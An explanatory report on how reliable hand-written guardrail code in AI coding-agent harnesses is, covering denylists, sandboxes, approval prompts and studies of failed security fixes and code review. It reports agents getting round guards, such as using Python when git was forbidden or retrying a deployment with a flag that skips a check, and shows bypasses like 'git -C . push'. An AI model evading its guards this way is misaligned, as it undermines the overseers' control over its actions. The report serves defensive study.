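# How reliable hand-written guardrail code for AI agents is, and how far its safety claims can be trusted

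## What guardrail code is and what is claimed for it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running shell commands, editing files, fetching web pages and calling other programs. The model only produces text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are structured requests such as "run this command", and a surrounding program called the harness carries them out. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses for coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source OpenCode. It defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model.

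Guardrail code, or a guard, is the set of explicit program rules in a harness that decide whether a proposed action may run. The term excludes trained models that judge actions, even when they do the same job. Guards vary widely in size. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about 100 lines, has little more than limits on steps, cost and time. Hermes, from Nous Research, has a 3,200-line approval module. It refuses twelve patterns in every mode, such as erasing the whole disk, and treats 47 more as dangerous.

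### One action, from proposal to execution

Suppose a developer lets Claude Code run npm scripts and git commits without asking permission, but forbids `git push`, the command that sends code to a shared server. The model proposes `npm test && git push`, which runs the project's tests and then pushes the code.

The harness first runs any hooks, small programs that the user has attached and that can refuse a call outright. It then splits the line at `&&` and compares each part with the denylist, a list of actions it refuses. `git push` is on the list, so the harness blocks the whole line. If nothing had matched, the harness would have checked the rules that require asking the user, then the session's general permission mode, and then the allowlist, a list of actions that run without asking. The checks run in this order because Anthropic gives a refusal priority over any permission, however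 specific. An instruction in the prompt may change what the model attempts, but the harness enforces the same rules regardless.

The model could also propose `git -C . push`, which has the same effect as `git push` but adds an option naming the current folder. The denylist entry doesn't match this command because it covers only commands that begin with `git push`. No allowlist entry matches either, so the harness asks the developer for approval. In Claude Code's "auto mode", the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026, a second language model usually decides whether to block the command instead, based on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

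A sandbox may provide a further safeguard after that decision. It uses the operating system or a virtual machine to limit what a program can reach, whatever command it runs. When Claude Code's optional sandbox is on, connecting to a server outside the approved list needs separate permission, however the agent wrote the push command. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs commands by default in a sandbox with no network access and with write access only to the working folder, and the agent has to ask before going beyond those limits.

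The splitting, the lists and the sandbox are plain code, while the second model's verdict and a person's answer to a prompt are judgements. Plain code also determines which actions the model checks. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools on a fixed read-only list and edits inside the project folder go ahead without a model check. On entering auto mode, the harness also uses a list of known cases to set aside permissions broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as a blanket permission for Python. Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". If a broad permission is missing from the list, the commands it allows run without a check by the second model.

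### "Hand-written" rules may come from an AI

A "hand-written" guard is one whose rules a person can read line by line, whoever or whatever wrote them. OpenCode, for example, uses a table of about 130 entries to decide how much of a command the permission covers when a user answers "always allow". The entry for `git` is 2, so approving one `git commit` permits later commits but not every git command. A language model wrote this table. The comment above it in OpenCode's source begins "Generated with following prompt" and reproduces the prompt.

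The tests added with the table cover fewer than ten of its entries, and one test contradicts the code. When a command is missing from the table, the function returns the whole command, which creates a narrow permission. The test passes only if the function returns just the first word, which would create a broad one.

Codex may also propose a new rule when it asks for permission. OpenAI's *Rules*, the manual page for this feature, advises users to review the suggestion carefully before accepting it. Because the agent can draft rules that restrict its own actions, evidence about AI-written code is directly relevant to guards. AI-written code here means code that a language model produced wholly or mostly, whether or not a person reviewed it.

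### What a safety claim asserts

A safety claim states that a guard maintains an invariant, a property that must hold on every path through the program and for every input. For example, "This rule blocks deletion" means that the guard refuses every command that deletes files. A test checks this for only one command. Because a shell allows endless ways to write the same deletion, tests cover a tiny fraction of these commands. Passing any number of tests therefore cannot prove the claim, though a single counterexample refutes it.

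An example in OpenAI's manual shows how a Codex rule can work as designed and still cover less than a summary of it suggests. The rule asks the user before the agent runs `gh pr view`, a command that displays a proposed code change on GitHub. Codex rules can include tests, which the harness checks when it loads them, and this rule has four. Three example commands must match the rule, and a fourth, `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, must not. The fourth also asks to display a proposed change, but has an option in the middle. All four tests pass, yet "asks before viewing a proposed change" would be an inaccurate summary because the rule doesn't cover the fourth command. Anthropic warns of the same limit in Claude Code, where a rule against a command covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

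Other claims are about repairs, such as "fixed in version 2.1". Vendors publish security flaws in advisories, which list the affected and fixed versions, and a flaw often receives a shared public identifier called a CVE. The person who reports a flaw often supplies a proof of concept (PoC), an input that demonstrates it, and developers replay the PoC to see whether their fix works. This tests only one input, although a claim that the flaw is fixed applies to every input that reaches it, so replaying the PoC would miss two kinds of faulty fix. An incomplete fix leaves the flaw reachable in some way, so that a later fix is needed. A regressive fix introduces a new fault or breaks intended behaviour.

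"All security tests pass" sounds more modest, but readers tend to take it as a claim about the guard rather than the tests. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, points out that routine automated checks do not verify that an allowlist covers every execution path. In a small review of five modules from agent projects, several of them permission guards, Kwon found one that made a permission meant for a single session permanent. A type checker would not have caught the error, because every type in the code was correct. Flaws can also remain after deliberate attacks on a program fail. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that exploitable flaws tend to depend on rare chains of conditions, so finding no flaw often means only that the attack never met those conditions.

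### A file tool confined to one folder

Take a harness whose file tools may touch a single folder, `/home/ana/site`. The invariant is that no file tool reads or writes a file outside it. The obvious guard compares the text of the requested path:

```python
ROOT = "/home/ana/site"

def text_check(path):
    return path.startswith(ROOT)
```

This check accepts `/home/ana/site/index.html` and refuses `/etc/passwd`, so a developer who tested only those two paths would be satisfied. But it also accepts `/home/ana/site/../notes.txt`. The `..` means "one folder up", so the operating system opens `/home/ana/notes.txt`, which is outside the `site` folder. The check accepts `/home/ana/site-old/page.html` too, which is in a different folder whose name starts with the same letters. It also accepts any symbolic link (an entry that points to another file) inside `site`, even if the file it points to is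 outside.

A better guard works out where the path leads before comparing:

```python
import os

def resolved_check(path):
    real = os.path.realpath(path)
    return real == ROOT or real.startswith(ROOT + "/")
```

`realpath` removes the `..` steps and follows links, and the added slash distinguishes `site` from `site-old`. `ROOT` must itself be a resolved path. Another program could still redirect a link between the check and the moment the tool opens the file. To deal with this, Claude Code confirms when it opens the file that the path still leads to the place it approved.

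Suppose a researcher now reports the `..` flaw, with a PoC that reads `/home/ana/site/../notes.txt`. The developers put the better check into the read tool:

```python
def read_file(path):
    if not resolved_check(path):
        raise PermissionError(path)
    return open(path).read()

def write_file(path, text):
    if not text_check(path):
        raise PermissionError(path)
    open(path, "w").write(text)
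```

The fix is incomplete because a write to the same path still goes through. The evidence for the fix wouldn't show this, since the proof-of-concept exploit fails, the new test passes, and the advisory lists the version as fixed. The new check could also be regressive. If Ana keeps a link in the folder to a shared image library that she wants the agent to read, the read tool now refuses to read the library, which it used to do.

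Real guards also gain coverage one tool at a time. In Claude Code, a rule against reading a file also blocks the tool that edits it and, since version 2.1.228, the Write tool, but the tool that edits notebooks still needs its own rule. Before version 2.1.268, a rule blocking a linked folder did not apply to paths that used the folder's real location.

The invariant is also limited because it covers only file tools. Anthropic notes in its developer guide that a guard that blocks edits under a folder does not stop the agent from running a script that opens files there. The University of Vermont tells its users more generally that file tools and shell commands can reach the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. The sandbox blocks this access through the shell, but in Claude Code it does not cover the built-in file tools, so for those tools a path check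 like Ana's has to work on its own.

### Why approval prompts are a weak fallback

When the rules do not settle a case, the traditional approach is to ask the user, which works only if the user reads the question. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August 2026. A high acceptance rate alone is weak evidence that users don't read the prompts, since most requests are harmless and should be approved.

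An experiment in the same article gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Developers guarding their own files may do better, but they would have to do much better for prompts to make up for gaps in the rules.

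Users also remove the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allowlist entry for shell commands by hand. Nearly all of them had allowed either every shell command or an interpreter such as Python, which in practice has the same effect. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) write in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that most developers would give in to "allow all" sooner or later.

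### Why the evidence has to come from elsewhere

A good deal therefore depends on guardrail code, but hardly anyone has measured how often it works. Barbaste and colleagues describe how eleven harnesses work without testing them, and Kwon's sample is five files. Most of the evidence is about ordinary software. It covers how often security fixes fail, what reviewers catch, and how secure AI-written code is. This evidence applies fairly well to guardrails because they are ordinary software too. Ana's `..` problem, for example, is a path traversal flaw, which web developers have been fixing for decades. But three differences affect how far the numbers apply to guardrails.

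A guard is designed to judge untrusted requests. They come from a model that may be mistaken, or that may be following instructions an attacker planted in a web page or file (prompt injection). Vyskočil and colleagues therefore treat the agent, everything it reads and all the code it writes as untrusted. Most other functions in a program receive well-meant input nearly all the time, so a flaw in a rare case can go untriggered for years, but a guard cannot rely on that.

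Guards also change quickly. Anthropic's page on permission rules alone lists changes in about ten versions of Claude Code, and Barbaste and colleagues found that Gemini CLI's releases between April and July 2026 mostly hardened the rule engine and the supply chain. Quick changes may close holes sooner, but each one could also repeat the mistake in `write_file`.

Agents try again when a guard blocks them. Vyskočil and colleagues cite reports of agents that were forbidden the `git` command and did the same work through a Python script. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case in which an agent's deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with a flag that skips the check. Agents can do this without malice, just by persisting with the task. If a guard stopped 95% of the ways to do something and an agent tried ten of them at random, the chance that at least one got through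 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real attempts are not random, and some harnesses limit them. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, stops the agent after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Even so, a blocked agent's next attempt may hit a flaw that an ordinary user would encounter once in a thousand sessions.

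## How often security fixes are incomplete or cause new faults

Most counts of failed security fixes come from open-source software, because its full history is public. Projects record each code change as a dated commit with a message explaining it. Developers usually repair a faulty security fix in a later commit, so researchers can estimate the failure rate by looking for fixes that needed a second fix. This method misses faulty fixes that nobody has noticed.

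### Where the 7% and 5% rates come from

The best-known estimate comes from Li and Paxson's 2017 paper, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*. They started with the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue of CVEs, and kept the entries that linked to a commit in a public code repository. This gave them 4,080 fixes for 3,094 CVEs in 682 projects.

The database listed more than one commit for 11.5% of these CVEs. Its analysts seldom return to an entry after publishing it, though, so Li and Paxson also searched each project's history for later commits whose messages cited the CVE or the original fix. This brought the total to 682 CVEs with several commits, or 22.0%. (The match with the number of projects is a coincidence.)

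Developers often split a fix into several commits, so a second commit doesn't prove that the first one failed. For 242 of the CVEs, all the commits came within 24 hours, and Li and Paxson treated these as a single fix. That left 440 CVEs, 14.2% of the total. They drew 50 of these at random and read the code changes. The original fix was incomplete in 26 cases and caused new faults in 17, including 4 cases where it did both. The other 11 had only harmless follow-ups, such as added tests or documentation.

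Applying the sample's shares to the 14.2% gives the rates for all CVEs in the study:

- incomplete: 26/50 × 14.2% = 7.4%
- regressive: 17/50 × 14.2% = 4.8%

Li and Paxson report these as about 7% and 5%. Adding the two overstates the total, because four cases are in both groups. In all, 39 of the 50 had at least one kind of fault, which corresponds to about 11% of CVEs.

A different sample of 50 would have given somewhat different counts. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of this uncertainty, is 39% to 65% for incomplete fixes (26 of 50) and 22% to 48% for regressive ones (17 of 50). Multiplying these ranges by 14.2% gives roughly 5.5% to 9.3% for incomplete fixes and 3.2% to 6.8% for regressive ones.

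These ranges account only for sampling error. The search missed every follow-up whose message cited neither the CVE nor the original commit, and there had been little time for faults in the newest fixes to be found. Both make the estimate too low, so Li and Paxson treat it as a lower bound.

In this sample, developers took a median of 181.5 days to complete an incomplete fix and 33 days to correct a regressive one, usually with one more commit. Regressive fixes were probably corrected sooner because they break something that users notice, whereas software with an incomplete fix seems to work normally. Until the fix was completed, users who had installed the update would have had good reason to think the flaw was gone.

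### A newer count that is much lower

*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) used the May 2025 version of the same database, which linked 25,113 CVEs to open-source fixes. Three researchers examined all 1,646 cases for which the database listed more than one fix. They found 641 incomplete fixes and 119 that introduced a new bug, equal to about 2.6% and 0.5% of all 25,113 CVEs.

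Two of their examples, both from the Linux kernel, show how small the errors can be. In one, the kernel read a number of entries from a disk, and a very large number could cause an overflow. The fix added an upper limit, which in simplified form looked like this:

```c
int count = entries_on_disk();
if (count > MAX_ENTRIES)
    return ERROR;
```

`count` was a signed integer, so the program treated some very large values as negative numbers, which are below any maximum. Those values passed the check until a second fix, 18 days later, made `count` unsigned.

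The other example is a regressive fix. The kernel had not been checking the names of new network devices properly, so a developer added a check:

```c
err = check_device_name(name);
if (err)
    return ERROR;
```

The checking function returns 0 or more for a valid name, but the developer assumed that it returns only 0, so the new code rejected most valid names. A later fix changed the condition to `err < 0`.

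Errors like these are in both studies, so the gap between 7% and 2.6% needs another explanation. The two teams also differ on quick repairs, but allowing for that makes the gap wider. Qi and colleagues recorded the time from first to last fix for 518 of the incomplete fixes and 97 of the bug-introducing ones:

| Time from first to last fix | Incomplete | Bug-introducing |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 336 | 48 |
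| 1 to 30 days | 145 | 43 |
| 30 to 360 days | 33 | 5 |
| More than 360 days | 4 | 1 |

Li and Paxson would have excluded the 336 incomplete fixes that developers completed within a day. That would leave 182 of the 518, or 0.7% of all CVEs, which is a tenth of Li and Paxson's rate.

The main reason is probably that the teams used different sources. Qi and colleagues counted only the fixes listed in the database, which often lacks the late ones. Li and Paxson also searched project histories, which nearly doubled the share of CVEs with several commits, from 11.5% to 22.0%. The search seems to have mattered most for slow repairs. Half of the incomplete fixes in Li and Paxson's sample took six months or more to complete, whereas only 37 of the 518 in Qi and colleagues' newer study (7%) took more than 30 days.

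Record-keeping lowers the newer count in other ways. If the flaw left by a faulty fix gets its own CVE, the original entry may still list a single fix. Qi and colleagues found no CVE issued after 2020 whose first fix introduced a new vulnerability, and note that this coincided with a stronger emphasis on the rules for assigning new CVEs. Some vendors also neglect their entries. When a user pointed out that one CVE linked to the wrong commit, the vendor replied that he cared about fixing problems but not much about the bookkeeping, and the entry stayed wrong.

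Both studies therefore give lower bounds. Li and Paxson's gives the better estimate of how often fixes fail, because they looked for late repairs, but it is based on 50 cases from before 2017.

### Can tools recognise an incomplete fix?

These delays would matter less if a tool could recognise an incomplete fix on the day it was released. Qi and colleagues tested seven machine-learning models that other researchers had designed to find vulnerable code. Each model had to classify 738 vulnerable samples from before the final fix and 556 non-vulnerable samples from after it.

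All seven models scored below 50%. Answering "vulnerable" every time would have scored 57%. Five models recognised at most 14% of the vulnerable samples. The other two, Devign and ReVeal, recognised 63% and 50% of the vulnerable samples but also flagged more than half of the safe ones.

Five of the models had scored about 97% on an ordinary test of vulnerability detection, but a tool that always answered "safe" would have done as well, because about 97% of the samples in that test were safe. On the incomplete fixes, the models often gave a function the same label before any fix, after the incomplete fix and after the complete one. These versions can be nearly identical, since the median security fix in Li and Paxson's data changed only seven lines.

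The result provides little evidence about the large language models that now review code. Qi and colleagues excluded these models because their training data might have included the fixes in the test.

### Fixes that developers later rewrote

A third way to find failed fixes is to look at the code itself. Woo, Choi and Lee (2025), in *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, first examined 236 fixes that public records already described as incomplete. In 72% of them, the follow-up fix changed the same lines of code. They then wrote a program to search for this pattern among 8,100 fixes from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and checked its findings by hand. Developers had later rewritten part of 476 fixes (5.9%), not counting the cases already known.

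Some of these rewrites only tidied the code or solved compilation errors. Woo and colleagues classed a rewrite as security-related if its message cited the original fix or its CVE, or contained one of six keywords. This left 239 fixes, or 3.0%. That figure may be too high because two of the keywords, "fix" and "bug", could also match ordinary repairs. It may be too low because the program misses any follow-up that changes different lines from the original fix, as 28% of the known ones did. The program would have missed the repair of Ana's `write_file`, because that repair would not have changed the earlier fix to `read_file`.

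Woo and colleagues also found a rate of a few per cent. The 476 fixes that failed needed 557 follow-ups, of which public vulnerability databases mentioned only 86 (15.4%). The median delay was 64 days and the mean 168. So if a vendor's advisory says "fixed" and no correction appears, that is weak evidence that the fix was complete.

Missing corrections also affect people who copy code. Woo and colleagues searched 2,000 popular C and C++ projects and found that 95 contained at least one function with the incomplete version of a fix. For example, the PostgreSQL database project fixed a group of overflow flaws in 2014 and added a missing check in 2020. Greenplum, a data warehouse based on PostgreSQL, still had only the 2014 fix when Woo and colleagues examined it, and corrected the problem after they reported it. They also submitted ten reports about follow-up fixes missing from CVE records.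 Most of the teams that replied declined to change the CVE, some because they said the latest version was safe.

### Why the fixes failed

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, investigated why some security fixes in the Linux kernel are incomplete or incorrect. They searched 17 vulnerability databases, bug trackers and mailing lists for fixes publicly reported as such and found 26. This sample is too small and selective to give a failure rate, but they could study each case closely.

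Some developers treated the symptom of a crash without finding its cause. One fix removed a check that was crashing the system, and the program could then release the same piece of memory twice.

Other developers understood the flaw but overlooked similar code elsewhere. A fix for CVE-2016-7097 corrected several file systems but not tmpfs, which needed its own fix the following year. Ana's harness has the same mistake on a smaller scale.

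The remaining fixes contained errors of their own. One added a check to a loop but put it after a point where the program could leave the loop early, so some inputs never reached it. Another was supposed to clear two fields with nearly identical names, but the developer cleared the first one twice. The second field could leak data for 1,564 days before anyone corrected the mistake. Most of the 26 fixes took between 50 and 200 days to correct.

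Code added later can also bring back a flaw. In 2017, kernel developers applied one fix to the code for twelve types of processor. A year later, they added support for another type by reusing existing code without the fix. Liu and colleagues found this by searching 1,615 CVEs for fixes repeated across many similar modules, then checking by hand whether any module lacked the change.

*Mitigating Security Risks in Linux with KLAUS* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a larger study of the kernel, analysed 182 incorrect patches and traced most of the errors to changes in how the patched code reads and writes variables. Wu has since put the share of incorrect kernel patches at about 6%, though only some of these leave a flaw open or create a new one.

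Older studies of general bug fixes found higher rates. According to Li and Paxson, Gu and colleagues (2010) judged 9% of fixes to be bad in three Java projects, and Yin and colleagues (2011) found problems in 15% to 25% of fixes in several versions of Linux. These higher rates don't show that developers take more care over security fixes, because Li and Paxson's method misses many failures. They conclude that the comparison is undecided.

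Later edits may undo even a complete fix. In *Unveiling the Characteristics and Impact of Security Patch Evolution*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2024) followed the fixes for 1,046 CVEs in ten C and C++ projects. For 81.1% of the CVEs, developers later changed the fix or code connected with it, and for 29.6% they did so within 90 days. Most of these edits are normal maintenance, so these figures don't measure how often fixes fail. But for 93.2% of the fixes, the authorship of the patched code changed, and a new author may not know that an odd-looking condition is there to stop an attack.

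### Flaws that attackers exploited

Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, tracks zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before the vendor has a fix, and counts how many resemble flaws the vendor had already dealt with. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, counted 6 such variants among the 24 zero-days detected that year (25%). Stone (2022) counted at least 9 among the 18 detected in the first half of 2022, and four of those nine were variants of zero-days from 2021. For the whole of 2022, Google counted 17 of 41 (41%).

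Several of these variants existed because a fix had failed. In 2019, Microsoft fixed a flaw in Internet Explorer that attackers were already using, but the original proof of concept still worked until a second update. Two months later, a new attack reached the same kind of flaw after a small change to the code. Google attributed this attack and three earlier ones to the same group, which had used the same method each time.

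More often, the fix stopped the proof of concept from working but left the flaw in place. In two of the 2022 cases, one in Windows and one in the Chromium browser, developers had blocked the route that the proof of concept took, and attackers found another route to the same flaw. Apple's fix for an overflow in iOS checked that a size was below a maximum but didn't check for a minimum. Developers of WebKit, the engine of the Safari browser, fixed a flaw in 2013 and accidentally undid the fix in 2016. Attackers were exploiting the flaw in 2022.

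Li and Paxson's 7% is the share of fixes that failed. Stone's 25% and 50% are shares of exploited flaws that were related to a known flaw, so they can't be compared directly with the 7%.

Suppose vendors release 1,000 fixes, of which 70 are incomplete, and attackers exploit 9 of those 70 flaws along with 9 entirely new ones. Half of the exploited flaws are then variants, although only 7% of the fixes were incomplete. If 300 of the fixes had been incomplete and attackers had still exploited 9 of those flaws and 9 new ones, the share would also have been half. The share of variants isn't enough to work out how often fixes fail, because it also depends on which flaws attackers choose to exploit.

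Not every variant implies a failed fix. In 2014, a researcher reported an overflow in FreeType, a library that displays fonts, and its developers fixed it. In 2020, attackers used a flaw in the same function that came from a different arithmetic error. Stone counts it as a variant because a closer look at the function in 2014 might have found both. The totals are also small and include only detected attacks. Defenders who have studied a flaw may spot its variants more easily, which would raise the share of variants among detected attacks.

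The counts do show that attackers return to code where they have already found a flaw. Some of the 2020 attacks needed changes to only a line or two of an earlier exploit. In open-source projects, attackers can also find a flaw by reading the public fix. For more than half of the CVEs in Li and Paxson's data, the fix was public over a week before the flaw was announced.

### How far the rates apply to guards

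The failures in these studies closely resemble those a guard can have. Woo and colleagues describe a 2018 flaw in Electron, a widely used desktop application framework. A specially written link could make an application run any command, and the developers responded with a denylist. The list didn't account for differences in capitalization, so attackers could still bypass it, and the developers had to release a second fix. A command denylist in an agent harness has the same weakness, as `git -C . push` showed. Incomplete fixes have already occurred in agent software, including one in the PraisonAI framework.

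The percentages are harder to apply to guardrail code. More than 90% of the rewritten fixes that Woo and colleagues found were in C and C++ projects, and many involved memory-handling errors that are hardly possible in a guard written in Python or TypeScript. They also found that developers later rewrote only five of 1,034 fixes for cross-site scripting, an attack that plants code in a web page. The researchers attribute this to the well-known standard remedies for that flaw.

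Guards that check file paths also have a fairly standard remedy, which Ana's `resolved_check` uses. Fixes to these guards may therefore fail less than 7% of the time, provided that developers apply the remedy in every tool. No comparable remedy exists for recognising every shell command that deletes a file, and each fix to a command denylist usually adds only one pattern. If developers claim that such a fix blocks deletion in general, its failure rate is probably well above 7%, though none of these studies measured it.

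The repair times probably don't apply to harnesses at all, because they depend on how many people examine the code and how often a project releases new versions. A bad fix may last a much shorter time in a popular harness that changes every week than in the kernel, while a little-used harness may have nobody examining its code.

People wrote most of these fixes, and AI-written fixes may fail at a different rate. Li and Paxson's data end in 2016 and Woo and colleagues' data end in March 2023, before AI wrote much of the code in real projects.

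The chance that a guard has had at least one incomplete fix grows as it accumulates fixes. If we take 7% as a rough estimate for each fix and assume the chances are independent, the chance for a guard with ten fixes is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. In practice the chances are linked, because a developer who misunderstands a flaw once may do so again. The 52% also includes cases where no hole is still open, since later fixes may have closed those left by earlier ones.

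Whether such a hole matters depends on who is looking for it. A persistent agent may find one by chance, but someone who plants instructions for the agent in a web page can read the latest fix and try the nearest thing it doesn't cover, as the attackers in Stone's counts did.

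## What human and AI code reviewers catch

Many software projects don't accept a change until someone other than its author has reviewed it. The reviewer usually reads a diff, which shows the lines the author added and removed, and approves the change or asks for corrections. A reviewer who noticed the old check in `write_file` could have stopped Ana's developers from releasing an incomplete fix.

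To measure how often reviewers catch flaws, researchers can plant one in a code change and count the reviewers who report it. They can also search a project's records for flaws that its reviewers caught or missed.

### Experiments with planted flaws

Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review the code of a web application. *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) summarizes that study, reporting that the developers didn't find every flaw and that experienced reviewers did no better than the others.

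A larger experiment measured how often reviewers detected two flaws. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java code that let employees buy extra vacation days. Participants didn't know at first that the study was about security.

Eighty participants received a version that pasted an employee's ID straight into a database query. An attacker could type part of a query in place of the ID and change what the database does. This flaw, called SQL injection, is one of the best known in web software.

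The other 66 received a version that never checked the number of days. In simplified form, it looked like this:

```java
double cost(int days, int level) {
    return days * pricePerDay(level);
}
```

An employee who "bought" −5 days would receive money instead of paying it.

After the first review, Braz and colleagues told participants that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what or where it was. Anyone who hadn't found it could look again.

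| | SQL injection | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 66 |
| Found the flaw in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

SQL injection and a missing minimum-value check both come from trusting the user's input, and both are easy to fix. SQL injection is probably easier to spot because it looks suspicious to anyone who has seen it before. Participants who found it mostly said it was common and easy to notice. A missing check leaves no code to recognise, and participants who found it mostly credited a habit of checking user input.

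Flaws in guardrail code are often missing checks. Apple's failed iOS fix, for example, checked a size against a maximum but not a minimum.

At rates like these, a reviewer's approval may be very weak evidence that a guard has no holes. Suppose that half of all new guards have a hole, and that reviewers always approve a guard without one. If reviewers notice 21% of the holes, a guard that passes review still has a 44% chance of having one. If they notice 65%, the rate for SQL injection, the chance is 26%.

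The warning helped some participants, though part of the gain may have come from reading the code twice. An ordinary bug in the same code provides some evidence against this, since 76 participants found it in the first review and nobody found it in the second. But participants may have stopped reporting ordinary bugs once they knew the study was about security. Eight of those who missed the absent check said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the security flaw.

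### Telling reviewers to look for security flaws

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of instructions more directly by giving them to some reviewers from the start and not to others. They randomly assigned 150 participants to four groups, and all of them reviewed the same 160 lines of Java for registering users of a web service.

After a database error, the code wrote the user's details to a log, where other people might read them. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

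| Group | Participants | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Told to look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Told, and given a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Told, and given a 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a flaw. That figure compares odds (the number who found a flaw divided by the number who didn't), which exaggerates the change in probability. The share of reviewers who found the MD5 flaw roughly tripled. The share who found the log flaw grew much more, but the starting 3% was one person, who worked at a bank that sends warnings about this kind of logging.

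The checklists made no clear difference, although they included items pointing to both flaws and the shorter one left out everything irrelevant to the code. A few participants read the list only after their review or ignored it. Others didn't know enough to use it, including one who considered the choice of algorithm and decided that MD5 was a good one. But with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points.

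People who review a guard usually know that it is security code, so the instructed groups' results are probably the better guide to how well such people would do. More than half of the instructed reviewers still missed the log flaw. They may have tried less hard than developers working on their own project, and they had not seen the code before. But their task was easier than many real reviews, because the whole change fit on one page and contained everything they needed to find both flaws.

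Both experiments measured detection only. An instruction to look for flaws may also lead reviewers to report more flaws that don't exist.

### What reviewers caught and missed in Chromium

Records of real reviews avoid the artificial setting of an experiment but are harder to interpret. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied Chromium OS, an open-source operating system whose developers must have every change reviewed.

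One study searched the comments on 404,878 proposed changes to a software project for 105 terms such as "overflow" and "exploit", then checked the results by hand. This produced 516 reviews that had caught a security flaw. To find reviews that had missed one, the study traced security bugs that the project later fixed back to the changes that introduced them. This produced 374 reviews.

A case-control study, which compares two groups chosen by their outcome, can't show what share of flaws reviewers catch. The 516 successful reviews make up 58% of the total, but that percentage depends on how well each search worked. Suppose reviewers caught 1,000 flaws and the comment search found about half of them. If reviewers missed another 1,000, and a little over a third of those turned up later in the bug tracker, the counts would be about the same as in the study and the true detection rate would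 be 50%. If reviewers missed 4,000 and fewer than a tenth turned up, the counts would be about the same, but the true rate would be 20%.

The design is better for comparing types of flaw. If each search works equally well for every type, its gaps don't affect the comparison. These are some of the largest differences that Paul and colleagues found:

| Type of flaw | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
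| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Race condition (an error that depends on timing) | 73 | 10 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Missing or faulty input check | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
| Insufficient check that data is authentic | 0 | 13 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch flaws visible in a few lines and miss those that depend on a larger part of the code or appear only when the program runs. This is discouraging for guards, which consist mostly of input checks and access control.

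The searches probably didn't work equally well for every type of flaw. The search terms included "race", "leak" and the names of several dangerous functions, but not "validate" or "sanitize", so the searches may have missed cases where reviewers caught a missing input check. They are less likely to have missed cases where reviewers caught faulty access control, because the terms included "permission", "privilege" and "bypass".

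Di Biase and colleagues found a similar weakness in reviews of the Chromium browser. They collected 71 flaws that reviewers had caught and 114 that reviewers had missed. Seven of the missed flaws were command injections, which let an attacker choose a command for the program to run. None of the caught flaws were command injections, even though the researchers had searched for comments containing "command" and "injection". Seven cases are few, but command injection is among the most serious flaws an agent that runs shell commands can have.

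Reviewers rarely discuss security. Di Biase and colleagues examined a random sample of 1,155 review comments and found that 11 (about 1%) concerned a security flaw. Most changes probably contain no security flaw, so this share doesn't measure how many flaws reviewers missed. In some of the reviews that missed a security flaw, the new code had no tests, and developers added them only when they fixed the flaw.

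### More reviewers, larger changes

A project might assign more reviewers to make up for individual lapses. More than two reviewers took part in 39 of the 71 Chromium reviews that caught a flaw, which di Biase and colleagues treat as early evidence that larger groups catch more. But they didn't make the same count for the reviews that missed a flaw, where large groups may have been just as common.

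Paul and colleagues compared the two groups and found no significant effect of the number of reviewers. Meneely and colleagues (2014) found that Chromium files with more reviewers were more often vulnerable. This is probably because developers ask more people to review complicated or risky code, which has more flaws to begin with.

In Paul and colleagues' data, the best predictor of whether reviewers would miss a flaw was the number of folders the change affected, with more folders making a miss more likely. If a guard has checks in several tools, a complete fix may have to change all of them and so be harder to review. A fix to only one tool is easier to review but may leave the others exposed.

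Reviewers were more likely to catch a flaw if they had done a large share of the file's earlier reviews. Those who had done the most reviews overall were slightly less likely to catch one. Paul and colleagues suggest that these reviewers may have been tired or hurried, but they couldn't test either explanation.

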